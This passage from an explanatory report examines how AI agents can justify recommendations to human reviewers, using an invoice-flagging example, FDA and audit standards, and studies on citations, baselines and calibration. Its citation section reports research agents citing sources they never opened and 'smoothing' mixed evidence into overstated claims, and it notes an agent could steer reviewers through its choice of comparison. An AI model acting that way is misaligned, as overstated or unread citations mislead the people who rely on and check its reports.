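| Which variables the model used | Compare its output with what they know, look for other options, consult someone |
| Trusted outside sources, such as treatment guidelines | Validate the system's information, ask for more |
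| What other users decided and why | Understand colleagues' choices, compare cases |
| Where the model's data came from | Decide whether to use the system, set expectations |

Participants mentioned trusted outside sources most often. They also cared about who had made earlier decisions. One doctor would take a pain specialist's rejection of a recommendation more seriously than a third-year resident's.

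The catalogue defines actions very broadly, including changes in what people think or feel. These came up 2,190 times, compared with 270 for actions such as phoning a pharmacist and 200 for using the system itself. One doctor would "trust the application more" after seeing which variables it used. That isn't enough to make an explanation actionable under the definition used here, because the trust could be misplaced. The study also relied on imagined situations and didn't measure whether anyone's decisions improved.

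It is still a useful checklist for designers, who can name the action they expect each piece of information to prompt and then see whether people take it. For example, a clerk who reads the sentence about the unread mailbox should search the mailbox for an amendment. If clerks rarely do, the company needs to change the sentence or give them access to the mailbox.

### The US rule on clinical software

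US law already sets a standard for explaining software's recommendations to doctors and other health professionals. Such software doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as test results or guidelines, and it must support the professional's decision. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them. Software that doesn't meet all four is still legal, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device.

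FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (version of 29 January 2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The nonbinding guidance recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested the software. The output should also include a note of anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. Developers should put the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the reader.

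Two of the FDA's examples show how much access to sources matters. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The FDA does not count the cancer program as a device because it gives doctors the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it counts as a device.

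A lot of general information about a model doesn't make up for missing information about the case. In another example, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and doctors know it was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. Its explanation isn't actionable because they can't see which facts from the patient's record it considered or which mattered most. They also don't know enough about the training cases to judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

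The FDA also considers whether the doctor has time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion, however good its explanation, so a program that warns of sepsis is a device. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the agency still hasn't clarified which decisions are time-critical.

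This standard is easier to meet than Fok and Weld's, because a doctor has to be able to review the basis for a recommendation but doesn't have to be able to verify the answer. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events from familiar facts such as blood pressure and smoking, if the program meets the other criteria. If the same program predicted an event within the next 24 hours, the agency would regulate it.

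### Records that an outside auditor can follow

Auditors have to explain their work to people who weren't there. PCAOB's *AS 1215*, a standard from the board that oversees audits of US public companies, requires records that let "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" understand what the auditors did, what evidence they found, what they concluded, and who did and reviewed the work. An amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026, but the test already appeared in the text published in the Federal Register (2004).

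The records have to identify the documents the auditors inspected, for example by check number. Auditors also have to keep information that contradicts their conclusions on significant issues. A spoken explanation alone can't make up for inadequate records.

The standard covers auditors' own work, so it doesn't apply to an AI agent that advises a company's clerk. But it is a helpful model for the record behind a flag. For invoice 4471, the record would identify the contract and include the price clause and any email suggesting that the price had changed. It would also show who decided to hold or pay the invoice, and when.

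The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has applied similar principles to AI. Its *AI in audit* (2025) suggests that auditors may need to document less about an AI tool if they check all its outputs against the sources it cites. This is close to Fok's view of faithfulness, since someone who has checked an answer needs to know less about how the tool produced it.

Even a correct output can mislead an auditor who misunderstands what it covers. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) gives the example of a tool that looks for leases in contracts and summarises only the relevant sections. An auditor might mistake the result for a complete summary of the contracts.

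The US clinical and audit standards differ mainly in when someone reads the explanation:

| | Clinical software | Audit records |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | A health professional with suitable training | An experienced auditor from outside |
| When they read it | Before deciding on treatment | After the work, sometimes years later |
| Sources | The guidelines or studies behind the recommendation | The specific documents that the auditors inspected |
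| Unfavourable information | Missing or unexpected patient data | Evidence against the conclusion |
| Time to read it | Urgent decisions don't qualify | No limit |

A company that followed only the audit standard might produce a complete file that the clerk has no time to read before the payment goes out. It could instead show the clerk the four-sentence message with a link to the contract, and keep the full record for anyone who reviews the decision later. Neither standard requires proof that people make better decisions with the information, so the company would still have to test whether its own clerks do.

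## Citing the source records

Citing a record gives the reviewer an easier question to answer. If the agent only flags invoice 4471 as an overcharge, the clerk has to work out whether it is one. When the agent also cites the contract, the clerk can start by opening it to check whether it sets the price at €40.00. A matching price doesn't prove the flag is right, because the company may have agreed to a new price since. But the clerk has confirmed part of the case and knows what is left to check.

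### From a database to a single line

Citations differ in how much searching they leave to the reviewer. The agent could cite the company's purchasing database, the supplier's contract, or clause 7.2 of that contract.

To check the claim that invoice 4471 is €8,200 too high, the clerk can confirm the agreed price in the contract, the billed price on the invoice and the number of units delivered on the delivery note. The times below are invented, and each total includes one minute for searching the shared mailbox. The saving comes from the earlier time account, in which the clerk needs 15 minutes without the agent.

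| What the agent cites | Contract price | Billed price | Units delivered | Total check | Saving per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The database | 6 min | 1 min | 4 min | 12 min | −0.9 min |
| The documents | 1.2 min | 0.3 min | 0.5 min | 3 min | 8.1 min |
| The exact lines | 0.2 min | 0.1 min | 0.2 min | 1.5 min | 9.6 min |

If the agent named only the database, the clerk would finish sooner without the agent. Most of the time saved comes from naming the documents. Pointing to the exact lines saves another minute and a half, and would save more if the contract were 80 pages long.

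An exact citation can also cause a reviewer to miss relevant text nearby. A clerk who jumps straight to the price clause may not see a clause on the next page that lets the supplier raise prices once a year. A link that opens the whole contract at the cited line is therefore safer than one that shows only that line.

### Experiments with links and highlights

In an early test in legal publishing, Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, timed two experienced editors as they corrected AI summaries of court cases. One version of the software shaded the words in the case that the model had given the most weight, and another highlighted the sentences whose wording overlapped most with the summary.

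The shading cut the median time per case from 148 seconds to 83. The highlighted sentences made no real difference (118 seconds against 120). The editors often found the highlights slightly misplaced, so they checked them as well as the summary.

This was a pilot with only two editors, and the researchers didn't measure the quality of the corrected summaries. One editor trusted the shaded version more because the model "did look at whole case", but the software had weights for only about the first 4,800 words and left the rest unshaded. In a long case, the editor's impression would have been wrong.

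More recent legal work makes the citations more exact. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype for summaries of depositions, which are transcripts of testimony under oath. The transcripts average about 3,760 lines. The prototype attaches page and line numbers to each key fact, and a lawyer can click to jump to the passage.

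In one example from Farzi and colleagues, a summary puts the value of a life insurance policy at $10 million. The cited lines support the amount but don't show that it was for life insurance. A lawyer who clicked the citation and checked only the figure would miss this. Their prototype uses a language model to mark such citations as insufficient, but the paper reports no test with lawyers, so nobody knows yet whether it helps.

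Four other experiments measured both speed and accuracy:

- Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, asked people to check summaries of basketball games. In one version, they could hover over a number to see which cell of the statistics table it came from. Some summaries contained a number from the wrong cell.
- Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, linked each phrase of an AI summary to a passage in a patient's medical note. The participants, most of them from a patient and family advisory council, answered questions about the notes. Half of the summaries contained real mistakes by GPT-4.
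- *HoT* (2025) had students judge AI answers to maths and reading questions. Matching highlights showed which facts in the question each part of the answer used.
- Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had people judge details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, 30% of which were wrong. Some people got the whole article and others the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer.

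| Study | People | Time with the aid | Time without | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | 60 | 20% less | – | Found errors equally often |
| Kambhamettu and colleagues | 20 | 1.8 min | 2.9 min | With faulty summaries, 70% of answers right instead of 12.5% |
| *HoT* | 63 | 47 s | 62 s | Caught 55% of wrong answers instead of 72% |
| Irons and colleagues | 108 | 33 s | 46 s | 83% of judgments right instead of 86%, not a significant difference |

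People worked 20% to 38% faster with the aid in all four, but the effect on accuracy ranged from a large improvement to clear harm. This may be because a link helps people find an error only if it leads to evidence of the error. In the medical notes, a false phrase often linked to a passage that contradicted it. The highlights in *HoT* marked facts from the question, which could all be correct even if the AI then made an arithmetic mistake. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this is only a guess.

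The improvement with medical notes is probably larger than a hospital would see, because the questions were about the points the summaries got wrong and a typical note was only about 300 words long. Medical experts found only 129 of 159 links completely correct, and they usually needed 10 to 25 minutes to check a single summary and its links.

*HoT* predicts that highlights will improve accuracy overall because models are right more often than wrong. With highlights, students accepted 84% of correct answers instead of 79%. But on these figures, that gain outweighs the loss on wrong answers only if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. With an agent that is right 62% of the time, like the one that flagged invoice 4471, the same effects would lower accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

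How the system creates the links also matters. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had the model write a placeholder for each number, which software then replaced with the value from the table. More than 99% of the links pointed to the right cell. When software instead searched the table for matching values after the model had written the text, fewer than half of the links were correct, because the same number can appear in many cells. The words around a correctly linked number can still be wrong.

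### A quotation or an argument

Irons and colleagues also gave a third group of 54 people an AI-written explanation instead of the article or its paragraphs. This group was the fastest, at 25 seconds per judgment, but it accepted 86.5% of the AI's answers although only about 70% were right. It caught significantly fewer errors than either other group. People who saw the retrieved paragraphs accepted slightly too few answers (64.7%).

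The comparison is a little unfair to explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants had good reason to trust it. In fact, the researchers had instructed that AI to justify each answer. But an agent that writes a rationale for its own recommendation does much the same thing, and a clerk may not realise that the rationale is one-sided.

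Short excerpts may also be a poor substitute for the full record when a claim draws on several parts of it. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with the AI explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with the retrieved paragraphs, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. An agent could support a simple claim about price by quoting the price clause, but the clerk may need to read more of the contract to check a claim that the supplier has broken it.

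Even good links to source records save no time if the reviewer has to check everything. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases, with charts beside the matching text. They found the pairing useful for locating information, but their reviews took as long as before because they were responsible for the result and verified all of it. To save time, a company has to decide which claims its reviewers may leave unchecked.

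### Four ways a citation can fail

A citation can look fine and still be useless or misleading. For invoice 4471, the possible failures include these:

| Failure | Example | How the clerk could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The record doesn't exist | The agent cites a contract number that nobody ever issued | The link doesn't open |
| The record doesn't support the claim | The €40.00 in the contract is the price of a different product | By reading the clause |
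| The agent didn't use the record | The agent flagged the invoice because of the supplier's past mistakes and found the contract afterwards | From a log of what the agent opened, and when |
| The record is out of date | A newer contract has replaced the one cited | By checking the date and looking for a later version |

Invented records are a known problem in research. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of citations in computing education research, lists several audits from 2026 that looked for them, including one of 2.5 million biomedical papers. They are less of a problem for agents that search the web and link to what they find. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that more than 94% of links worked for 12 of the 14 models it tested. Software can also catch a dead link before a reviewer sees it.

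**Missing support** is much more common and harder to catch. In the same test, the linked pages were usually on topic but didn't support the specific claims up to nearly half the time. A reviewer who only glances at the page will probably think the citation is fine.

More capable models may not solve this. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave 22 models research questions and abstracts of related papers. The models overstated how far those papers answered the questions, even though, when asked for a yes or no, they often judged correctly that a question was still open. The more capable models made better judgments, but their ordinary answers differed more from those judgments.

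Agents also often cite records they haven't opened. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined which pages two agents opened while writing research reports. OpenAI's Luna 5.6 opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna relied almost entirely on excerpts from search results, with a median length of 585 characters.

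An excerpt may contain the fact the agent needs, so these citations weren't necessarily wrong. But an agent that hasn't opened the page can't know about an exception further down. An agent that reaches a conclusion and then searches for a source is also likely to choose one that agrees. The clerk can still check the claim against the contract, but shouldn't take the citation as a sign that the agent read the contract carefully.

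**Out-of-date records** are hard to spot because the citation may be accurate. Research on AI is an extreme case. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) looked at 40 studies and found that 35 included a model family that newer ones had already replaced. The newest model in each study was typically 281 days old when the study appeared. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a much larger audit, found that papers from 2026 most often tested GPT-4o and GPT-4. An agent could cite one of these papers correctly and still mislead a reader about what AI can do now.

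Most business records don't age this fast, and neither study measured how often agents cite old ones. But a signed amendment can make a contract obsolete in a day, so the agent should give the contract's date and mention whether it looked for a later version.

### How often people open citations

Citations help people check a claim only if they open them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a month of browsing data from 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only the first three sources and collected the summaries in April, after the searches.

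Other measures are also low. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found that 1.3% of messages to ChatGPT in July 2025 led to a visit to an outside site, though not all of those visits came from citations. Users of Asta, a tool for scientific research, had more reason to look at the sources, but *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) gives average click rates of 5.5% for high-quality reports and 3.8% for low-quality ones, even though the low-quality reports needed more checking for errors.

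Most of these people were looking something up and weren't accountable for a decision. A clerk whose mistake could lose the company €8,200 would presumably open the contract more often. The company can check this by recording how often clerks open the cited documents before accepting a flag.

*Seeing to Think* (2026) compared several ways of showing citations to people who were writing essays with a chatbot. The results suggest that people read sources more often when they have to expand them deliberately. But the essays contained about the same number of citations whichever way the citations were shown.

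### Trust without checking

People may trust an answer more simply because it has citations. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some people, the citations were links the system had found for earlier participants' questions, so they were usually irrelevant to the answer.

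Participants rated answers with citations as more trustworthy, even when the citations were random. Trust ratings were higher with relevant citations than with random ones, but no higher with five citations than with one. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least once.

People who checked gave lower ratings. Ding and colleagues argue that people check when they already have doubts, but some may have become doubtful after seeing a bad link. Participants also had no decision to make, so the study doesn't show that they would have acted on the answers. The *HoT* results are more worrying in that respect because students who saw highlights accepted more wrong answers.

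This effect isn't inevitable. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw retrieved paragraphs trusted the AI no more than people who had the whole article. The paragraphs were immediately available, and the researchers excluded responses from people who hadn't opened them. A bracketed citation number, by contrast, can reassure a reader who never checks the source.

### Conclusions that no single record supports

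A conclusion can be wrong even when every citation is accurate. Singha Roy and colleagues call one version of this **smoothing**, in which an agent combines mixed or limited evidence into a stronger claim than the evidence justifies. In one report, an agent cited three techniques that can each make a model cheaper to run and concluded that using them together would keep a very large model fast, although none of the evidence tested the combination.

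The researchers had a language model compare the main claims in reports from seven systems with the documents the reports cited. The model judged between 23% and 93% of the claims to be materially too strong, depending on the system and the set of questions. These rates may be too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of those judgments.

When the researchers gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Doing only one of these helped less.

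The flag on invoice 4471 also combines several records. Even if the contract price, the billed price and the delivery of 1,000 units are all correct, they show an overcharge only if the contract price applied to this order. The agent could cite evidence for that step too, such as the order date and the clause that fixes the price until the end of the year, so that the clerk can check the reasoning as well as the numbers.

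A citation can't show that the agent chose the right records. If the supplier has two contracts, one for standard parts and one for urgent orders, the agent might cite the standard price for an urgent order. Every link would open and every figure would match the cited contract, so the clerk would have to look in the supplier's file to discover the other one. Nor can a citation point to a record the agent never saw, such as an amendment in the shared mailbox. For large invoices, it may be worth having the clerk read the supplier's file before opening the agent's links.

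## Stating what the recommendation is compared with

The invoice shows that the supplier billed €48.20 a unit, but not whether that is a high price. Words like "high", "unusual" and "better" mean little without a comparison baseline, which is the value, case or expectation that a recommendation compares something with. The choice of baseline can reverse the reviewer's decision. Suppose the supplier's previous invoice, which the company paid, charged €47.50 a unit.

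| Baseline | Baseline price | How far €48.20 is above it | What the clerk would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract | €40.00 | 20.5% | Hold the invoice |
| The previous invoice | €47.50 | 1.5% | Pay it |

Both percentages are correct, and from the two together the clerk can see that the previous price was already well above the contract price. Either the company agreed to an increase or it overpaid last time. If an amendment set the price at €47.50, the excess on invoice 4471 is €700 instead of €8,200.

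### Why this rather than that

Philosophers have made a similar point about explanations in general. Lipton's *Making a Difference* describes a famine in India that a peasant blames on drought and an official at the World Health Organization blames on the government's failure to store food. Both are causes, but the drought explains why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, while the lack of stored food explains why it happened in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought.

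Lipton calls the alternative in a "why this rather than that" question the foil. A cause explains why one thing happened rather than another only if it made a difference between them. For example, steroids explain why one runner beat another only if the loser didn't take them too.

A useful test of an agent's reason is to check which alternatives it rules out. "The price is above the contract price" explains why the clerk should hold invoice 4471 rather than pay it in full, but not why the clerk should hold the whole invoice rather than pay the undisputed €40,000. The agent would need another reason for that, perhaps that the payment system can't split an invoice.

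It also doesn't explain why the agent flagged this invoice and not the previous one, which was also above the contract price. If the agent flags only prices more than 20% above the contract price, it didn't flag the previous invoice because that price, €47.50, was 18.75% above. A clerk who knows this has a reason to check the previous invoice too.

Miller's (2017) survey of philosophy and psychology, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this idea to AI research. Most of the philosophers Miller cites think that every "why" question has a foil, even if the asker doesn't mention it. Others think that people sometimes ask out of curiosity about how something happened, and ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. Reviewers who question a recommendation usually expected something else, so on either view their questions are contrastive.

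Contrastive questions are also easier to answer. Mentioning the six legs is enough to explain why a program labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider. A full explanation would have to cover the eyes, wings and everything else the program used.

It can be hard to tell which foil the person has in mind. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) gives the example of Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and supposedly answered that that was where the money was. The questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all, rather than why he chose banks.

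Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 people 15 short scenarios. Some chose the foil, the alternative a questioner probably had in mind. Others judged what could happen next, what was most similar to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead predicted the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what could happen next.

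Language models were less reliable. GPT-5.2's most common choice matched people's most common choice in 10 of the 15 scenarios, and the best of the four models matched it in 12. Newer models may do better, but an agent that states what its recommendation is compared with doesn't have to guess what the reviewer expected.

### Price recommendations at Zara

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) offers some evidence of what a comparison can do in a real workplace. It examines how managers at the fashion retailer Zara used a tool that recommended price cuts during clearance sales. One manager in each country set the prices, usually every week, and could have hundreds to decide. The tool forecast demand and recommended the prices that should bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the tool raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

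When Zara introduced the tool more widely, managers often ignored its recommendations, even though their incentive pay depended on revenue. In the winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61.0% of the tool's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries with franchises. They often cut prices that the tool recommended leaving alone. The median cut was zero in the tool's recommendations and 19.9% in the managers' decisions.

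The managers were probably using a different comparison. Before they had the tool, their weekly reports showed when each category of stock would run out, and they usually cut the price if that date was after the end of the sale. The tool's screen still showed that date prominently. Judged by that date, a recommendation that would leave clothes unsold looks like a mistake, but a company can earn more by selling fewer items at a higher price. In countries with company-owned stores, each extra week the stock would last made managers about 0.9 percentage points more likely to override the tool.

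Zara changed the screen twice. In summer 2011 it added the measure that the tool was trying to maximise:

Y = clearance revenue ÷ value of the starting stock at regular prices

This had no significant effect on how often managers followed the recommendations. In summer 2012 Zara added a reference point, the manager's own Y for the same product group and week of the previous year's sale. A manager who sees a Y of 40 may not know whether that is good, but if last year's figure was 45, the manager knows that this year's sale is going worse. After this change, franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to other managers, from the baseline of 46.4%.

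Zara made each change for all countries at once, so the researchers couldn't compare managers who had the new screen with managers who didn't. They used a method called difference-in-differences instead:

effect = change among franchise managers − change among own-store managers

For example, if adherence had risen by 12 points among franchise managers and by 2.5 points among own-store managers, the estimated effect would be 9.5 points. The subtraction removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as an easier season, but not of anything else that affected only the franchises. The estimate is therefore right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

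The researchers chose own-store managers as the comparison group because those managers had helped to improve the screen, whereas franchise managers received the changes from outside. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*, own-store managers already took Y into account before it appeared on the screen, and their adherence rose only slightly. The study's simplest regression, which allows for their growing experience with the tool, shows no significant change in their adherence after the reference point appeared. If the reference point did help them, the 9.5 points understate its effect.

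The rise has other possible explanations. The new screen may simply have reminded franchise managers that the tool existed. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca reject this because the first change should have reminded them too. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that managers needed a year to get used to Y. Franchise managers also started lower and may have been catching up anyway.

The effect varied a lot among franchise managers. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among those who had followed the tool least, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Some of that pattern could be chance, because people with unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the average, but chance alone wouldn't explain why the average rose.

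It is harder to say whether the reference point led to better prices. Y was generally higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, but much else could have changed in three years. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that managers who deviated more earned less revenue, but this could also be because managers in difficult markets deviated more. The pilot is the best reason to think higher adherence was an improvement.

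The reference point also helped managers judge their own results rather than explaining any particular price. The closest equivalent for the clerk would be a monthly total of overcharges caught, shown next to last year's. So the study supports giving people a comparison for an unfamiliar number, but it is only indirect evidence about what to put in an invoice message.

### The baseline in a feature attribution

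A feature attribution measures each input's effect against a baseline, though the reviewer may not see which one. If a chart shows "unit price +0.52" for invoice 4471, the clerk can't tell which unit price would have had an attribution of zero.

Suppose a hospital's risk score adds 10 points for each unit of lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood of seriously ill patients. A patient's reading is 2.5 today and was 3.5 yesterday, and the population mean is 1.0. In a simple model like this, the contribution is

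10 × (today's reading − baseline reading)

If the average patient scores 20 and this patient is average in every other way, the results are:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Contribution of lactate | Today's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population mean (1.0) | 20 | +15 | 35 |
| The same patient yesterday (3.5) | 45 | −10 | 35 |

The score is 35 either way. The +15 explains why this patient's risk is higher than the average patient's, and the −10 explains why it is lower than yesterday. A doctor who sees only "lactate −10" could think the reading is healthy, while one who sees only "lactate +15" could miss that the patient is improving. In the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, the chart showed how far each variable was from the average, which helps explain why a patient's risk differs from the average patient's but not why it has changed since yesterday.

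More complicated models have the same problem. A widely used method called SHAP estimates what an input contributes by removing it and measuring how the output changes, averaged over different combinations of the other inputs. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software substitutes values from a background dataset. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) points out that every SHAP value is therefore a comparison with that dataset. In a model that adds up its inputs, an input of 3 contributes +3 if the background values are all zero. If they are random numbers between 0 and 10, which average 5, the same input contributes about −2.

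*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing a background dataset that fits the question. For example, to explain why a bank rejected one applicant when it accepted others, the background should be the accepted applicants rather than everyone who applied. Another option, described in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), is to sort past cases into clusters and use one as the background.

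A single reference value is easier to understand, but it has to mean something to the reviewer. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites Google's advice to use one only if it is informative. The contract price would be informative, but a price of zero would not.

These charts can have problems even when the baseline is named. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that different ways of calculating Shapley values give very different results, and that some credit inputs the model never uses.

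### Relative and absolute risk

A comparison of two risks can mislead a reviewer if it leaves out how large the risks are. Suppose the agent recommends a full review of every invoice from one supplier because its invoices are "four times as likely as average to contain an overcharge". A full review takes the clerk 15 minutes, which costs €10, and the average overcharge is €200.

| Average risk | This supplier's risk | Expected saving per invoice | Worth €10 of the clerk's time? |
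|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | €4 | No |
| 10% | 40% | €80 | Yes |

The relative risk is four in both rows, but the right decision differs. Similarly, in medicine, a drug that halves a patient's risk prevents one case for every 100 people treated if the risk falls from 2% to 1%, and one for every five if it falls from 40% to 20%. An agent can avoid this problem by giving both rates, such as "20 in 1,000 of this supplier's invoices, compared with 5 in 1,000 on average". The clerk can then work out the relative or the absolute difference.

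### Choosing the comparison group

An average also depends on which cases the agent includes. Suppose the agent recommends auditing a supplier because 6% of its invoices contain errors, compared with 4% for other suppliers. Most of this supplier's orders are urgent, and urgent orders produce more errors whichever supplier handles them.

| | This supplier's error rate | Other suppliers' error rate |
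|---|---|---|
| Urgent orders | 7% (80% of its invoices) | 8% (20% of their invoices) |
| Standard orders | 2% (20% of its invoices) | 3% (80% of their invoices) |
| All orders | 6% | 4% |

This supplier makes fewer errors on both kinds of order and looks worse overall only because it gets more of the difficult ones. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The company should compare urgent orders with urgent orders to find careless suppliers, and use the overall rate if it only wants to know where the most errors are.

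The group can also be too narrow. If the agent compares the supplier only with others that delivered the same part urgently in the same month, it may find just three invoices, and one error among them would give an error rate of 33%. The message should therefore include the number of cases in the group as well as what they have in common.

A supplier's own history is an easy baseline to find, but comparing invoices with it can miss a gradual change. If a supplier raised its price by 1.5% on every monthly invoice, the price would be almost 20% higher after a year. An agent that compared each invoice only with the previous one might flag none of them.

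### Experiments with contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation says why the system chose one option rather than another, and it can be shorter than a full explanation. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes a software agent that fetches coffee from a kitchen and needs a staff card to get in. The full explanation of why the agent took its own card contains six reasons, but the explanation of why it took its own card rather than a colleague's contains only two. Its own card was available, and it preferred to use that one.

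Winikoff then showed people scenarios with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. People who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than people who saw full ones, but not significantly more than people who saw no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who saw the full explanation were less confident than people who saw none that the system had acted correctly.

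When participants compared the two kinds of explanation directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others. Winikoff suggests that the foil was sometimes one people hadn't considered. In one scenario, the robot explained why it had flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than by tossing it, but didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip, which people may have wanted to know. The study measured trust and preference, so it doesn't show whether contrastive explanations help people catch mistakes.

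Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They asked 628 people to choose the best exercise for fictional characters, with recommendations from a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time. For Natalie, who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI recommended Pilates. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, and then why Pilates would do more for her flexibility. The ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of Pilates.

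| | Ordinary explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with the AI's help | 58% | 56% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 58% | 58% |
| Correct answers afterwards, without the AI | 39% | 47% |

Only the last difference in the table is significant, so people learned more from the contrastive explanations without making better decisions at the time. The learning could still be valuable for a clerk who reviews flags every day, but the researchers tested people immediately after the task and don't know whether the improvement lasts.

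Results are also modest for counterfactual explanations, which show how a different input would change the AI's output. Participants in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) estimated prices. Only interval-based explanations led to significantly better estimates than no explanation, and the types of explanation didn't differ significantly from each other.

### When the baseline steers the reviewer

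If the choice of baseline can reverse a decision, whoever chooses it can strongly influence the reviewer without stating anything false. A supplier defending invoice 4471 would mention the previous price, and an agent whose developers rewarded it for finding overcharges would mention the contract.

The exercise experiment shows how this could happen by accident. When the simulated AI was wrong, it recommended the wrong exercise people were most likely to choose, and the explanation compared it with a less popular wrong one. Buçinca and colleagues think this may be why the comparison didn't reduce overreliance, since participants could reasonably pick the better of two bad options. They suggest testing explanations that compare the recommendation with a better option.

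One remedy is to show two baselines. For invoice 4471, the agent could write:

> The price of €48.20 a unit is 20.5% above the contract price of €40.00 and 1.5% above the €47.50 on the supplier's previous invoice, which the company paid.

This takes about eight seconds to read, and the conflict between the two figures gives the clerk a reason to look for an amendment. A fact-checking experiment that Buçinca and colleagues cite provides some support for the idea. People relied less on a language model's wrong answers when they saw evidence both for and against a claim. But none of these studies tested showing two baselines for a price, so the company would have to find out whether its clerks make better decisions with them.

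Two baselines can still mislead if the agent is free to choose both. It could make almost any invoice look expensive by comparing the price with the contract and with the cheapest competitor. The company should decide in advance which comparisons the agent has to make, such as the contract price and the last price paid. Adding many more would lengthen the message and make it easier for a hurried clerk to find one that justifies paying. To save reading time, the agent could mention the last price paid only when it points to a different decision, as long as the clerk knows the agent always checks it.

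## Disclosing uncertainty

An agent can cite the right contract, compare the right prices and still be wrong about an overcharge. Its flag on invoice 4471 could be uncertain for several reasons, and the clerk can respond to each differently.

| Uncertainty about | For invoice 4471 | What the clerk can do |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Did the agent read both prices correctly? | Open the contract and the invoice |
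| The inference | Did the company agree to a higher price after signing the contract? | Look for an amendment |
| The agent's reliability on flags of this kind | Only 62 of the last 100 were right | Decide whether the flag is worth checking |

The clerk shouldn't add these risks together. Flags are wrong because the agent got a fact or an inference wrong, so the 62% already accounts for both kinds of error.

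### Calibration

An agent's stated probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it turns out to be right. If it gives each of 100 flags a 62% chance of being right and about 62 are, it is calibrated on those flags. If it had given each of them a 90% chance, it would have been overconfident.

A hundred flags give only a rough estimate. If 62 are right, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 71%, so the clerk shouldn't worry if only 58 of the next hundred are right.

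A calibrated figure can also be of little use. If 62 of an agent's 100 flags are right, an agent that gives every flag 62% is calibrated, but the clerk can't use the figure to tell one flag from another. Suppose the agent instead gives 95% to 40 of the flags, of which 38 are right, and 40% to the other 60, of which 24 are right. Both figures are calibrated, but now the clerk knows which flags are probably right.

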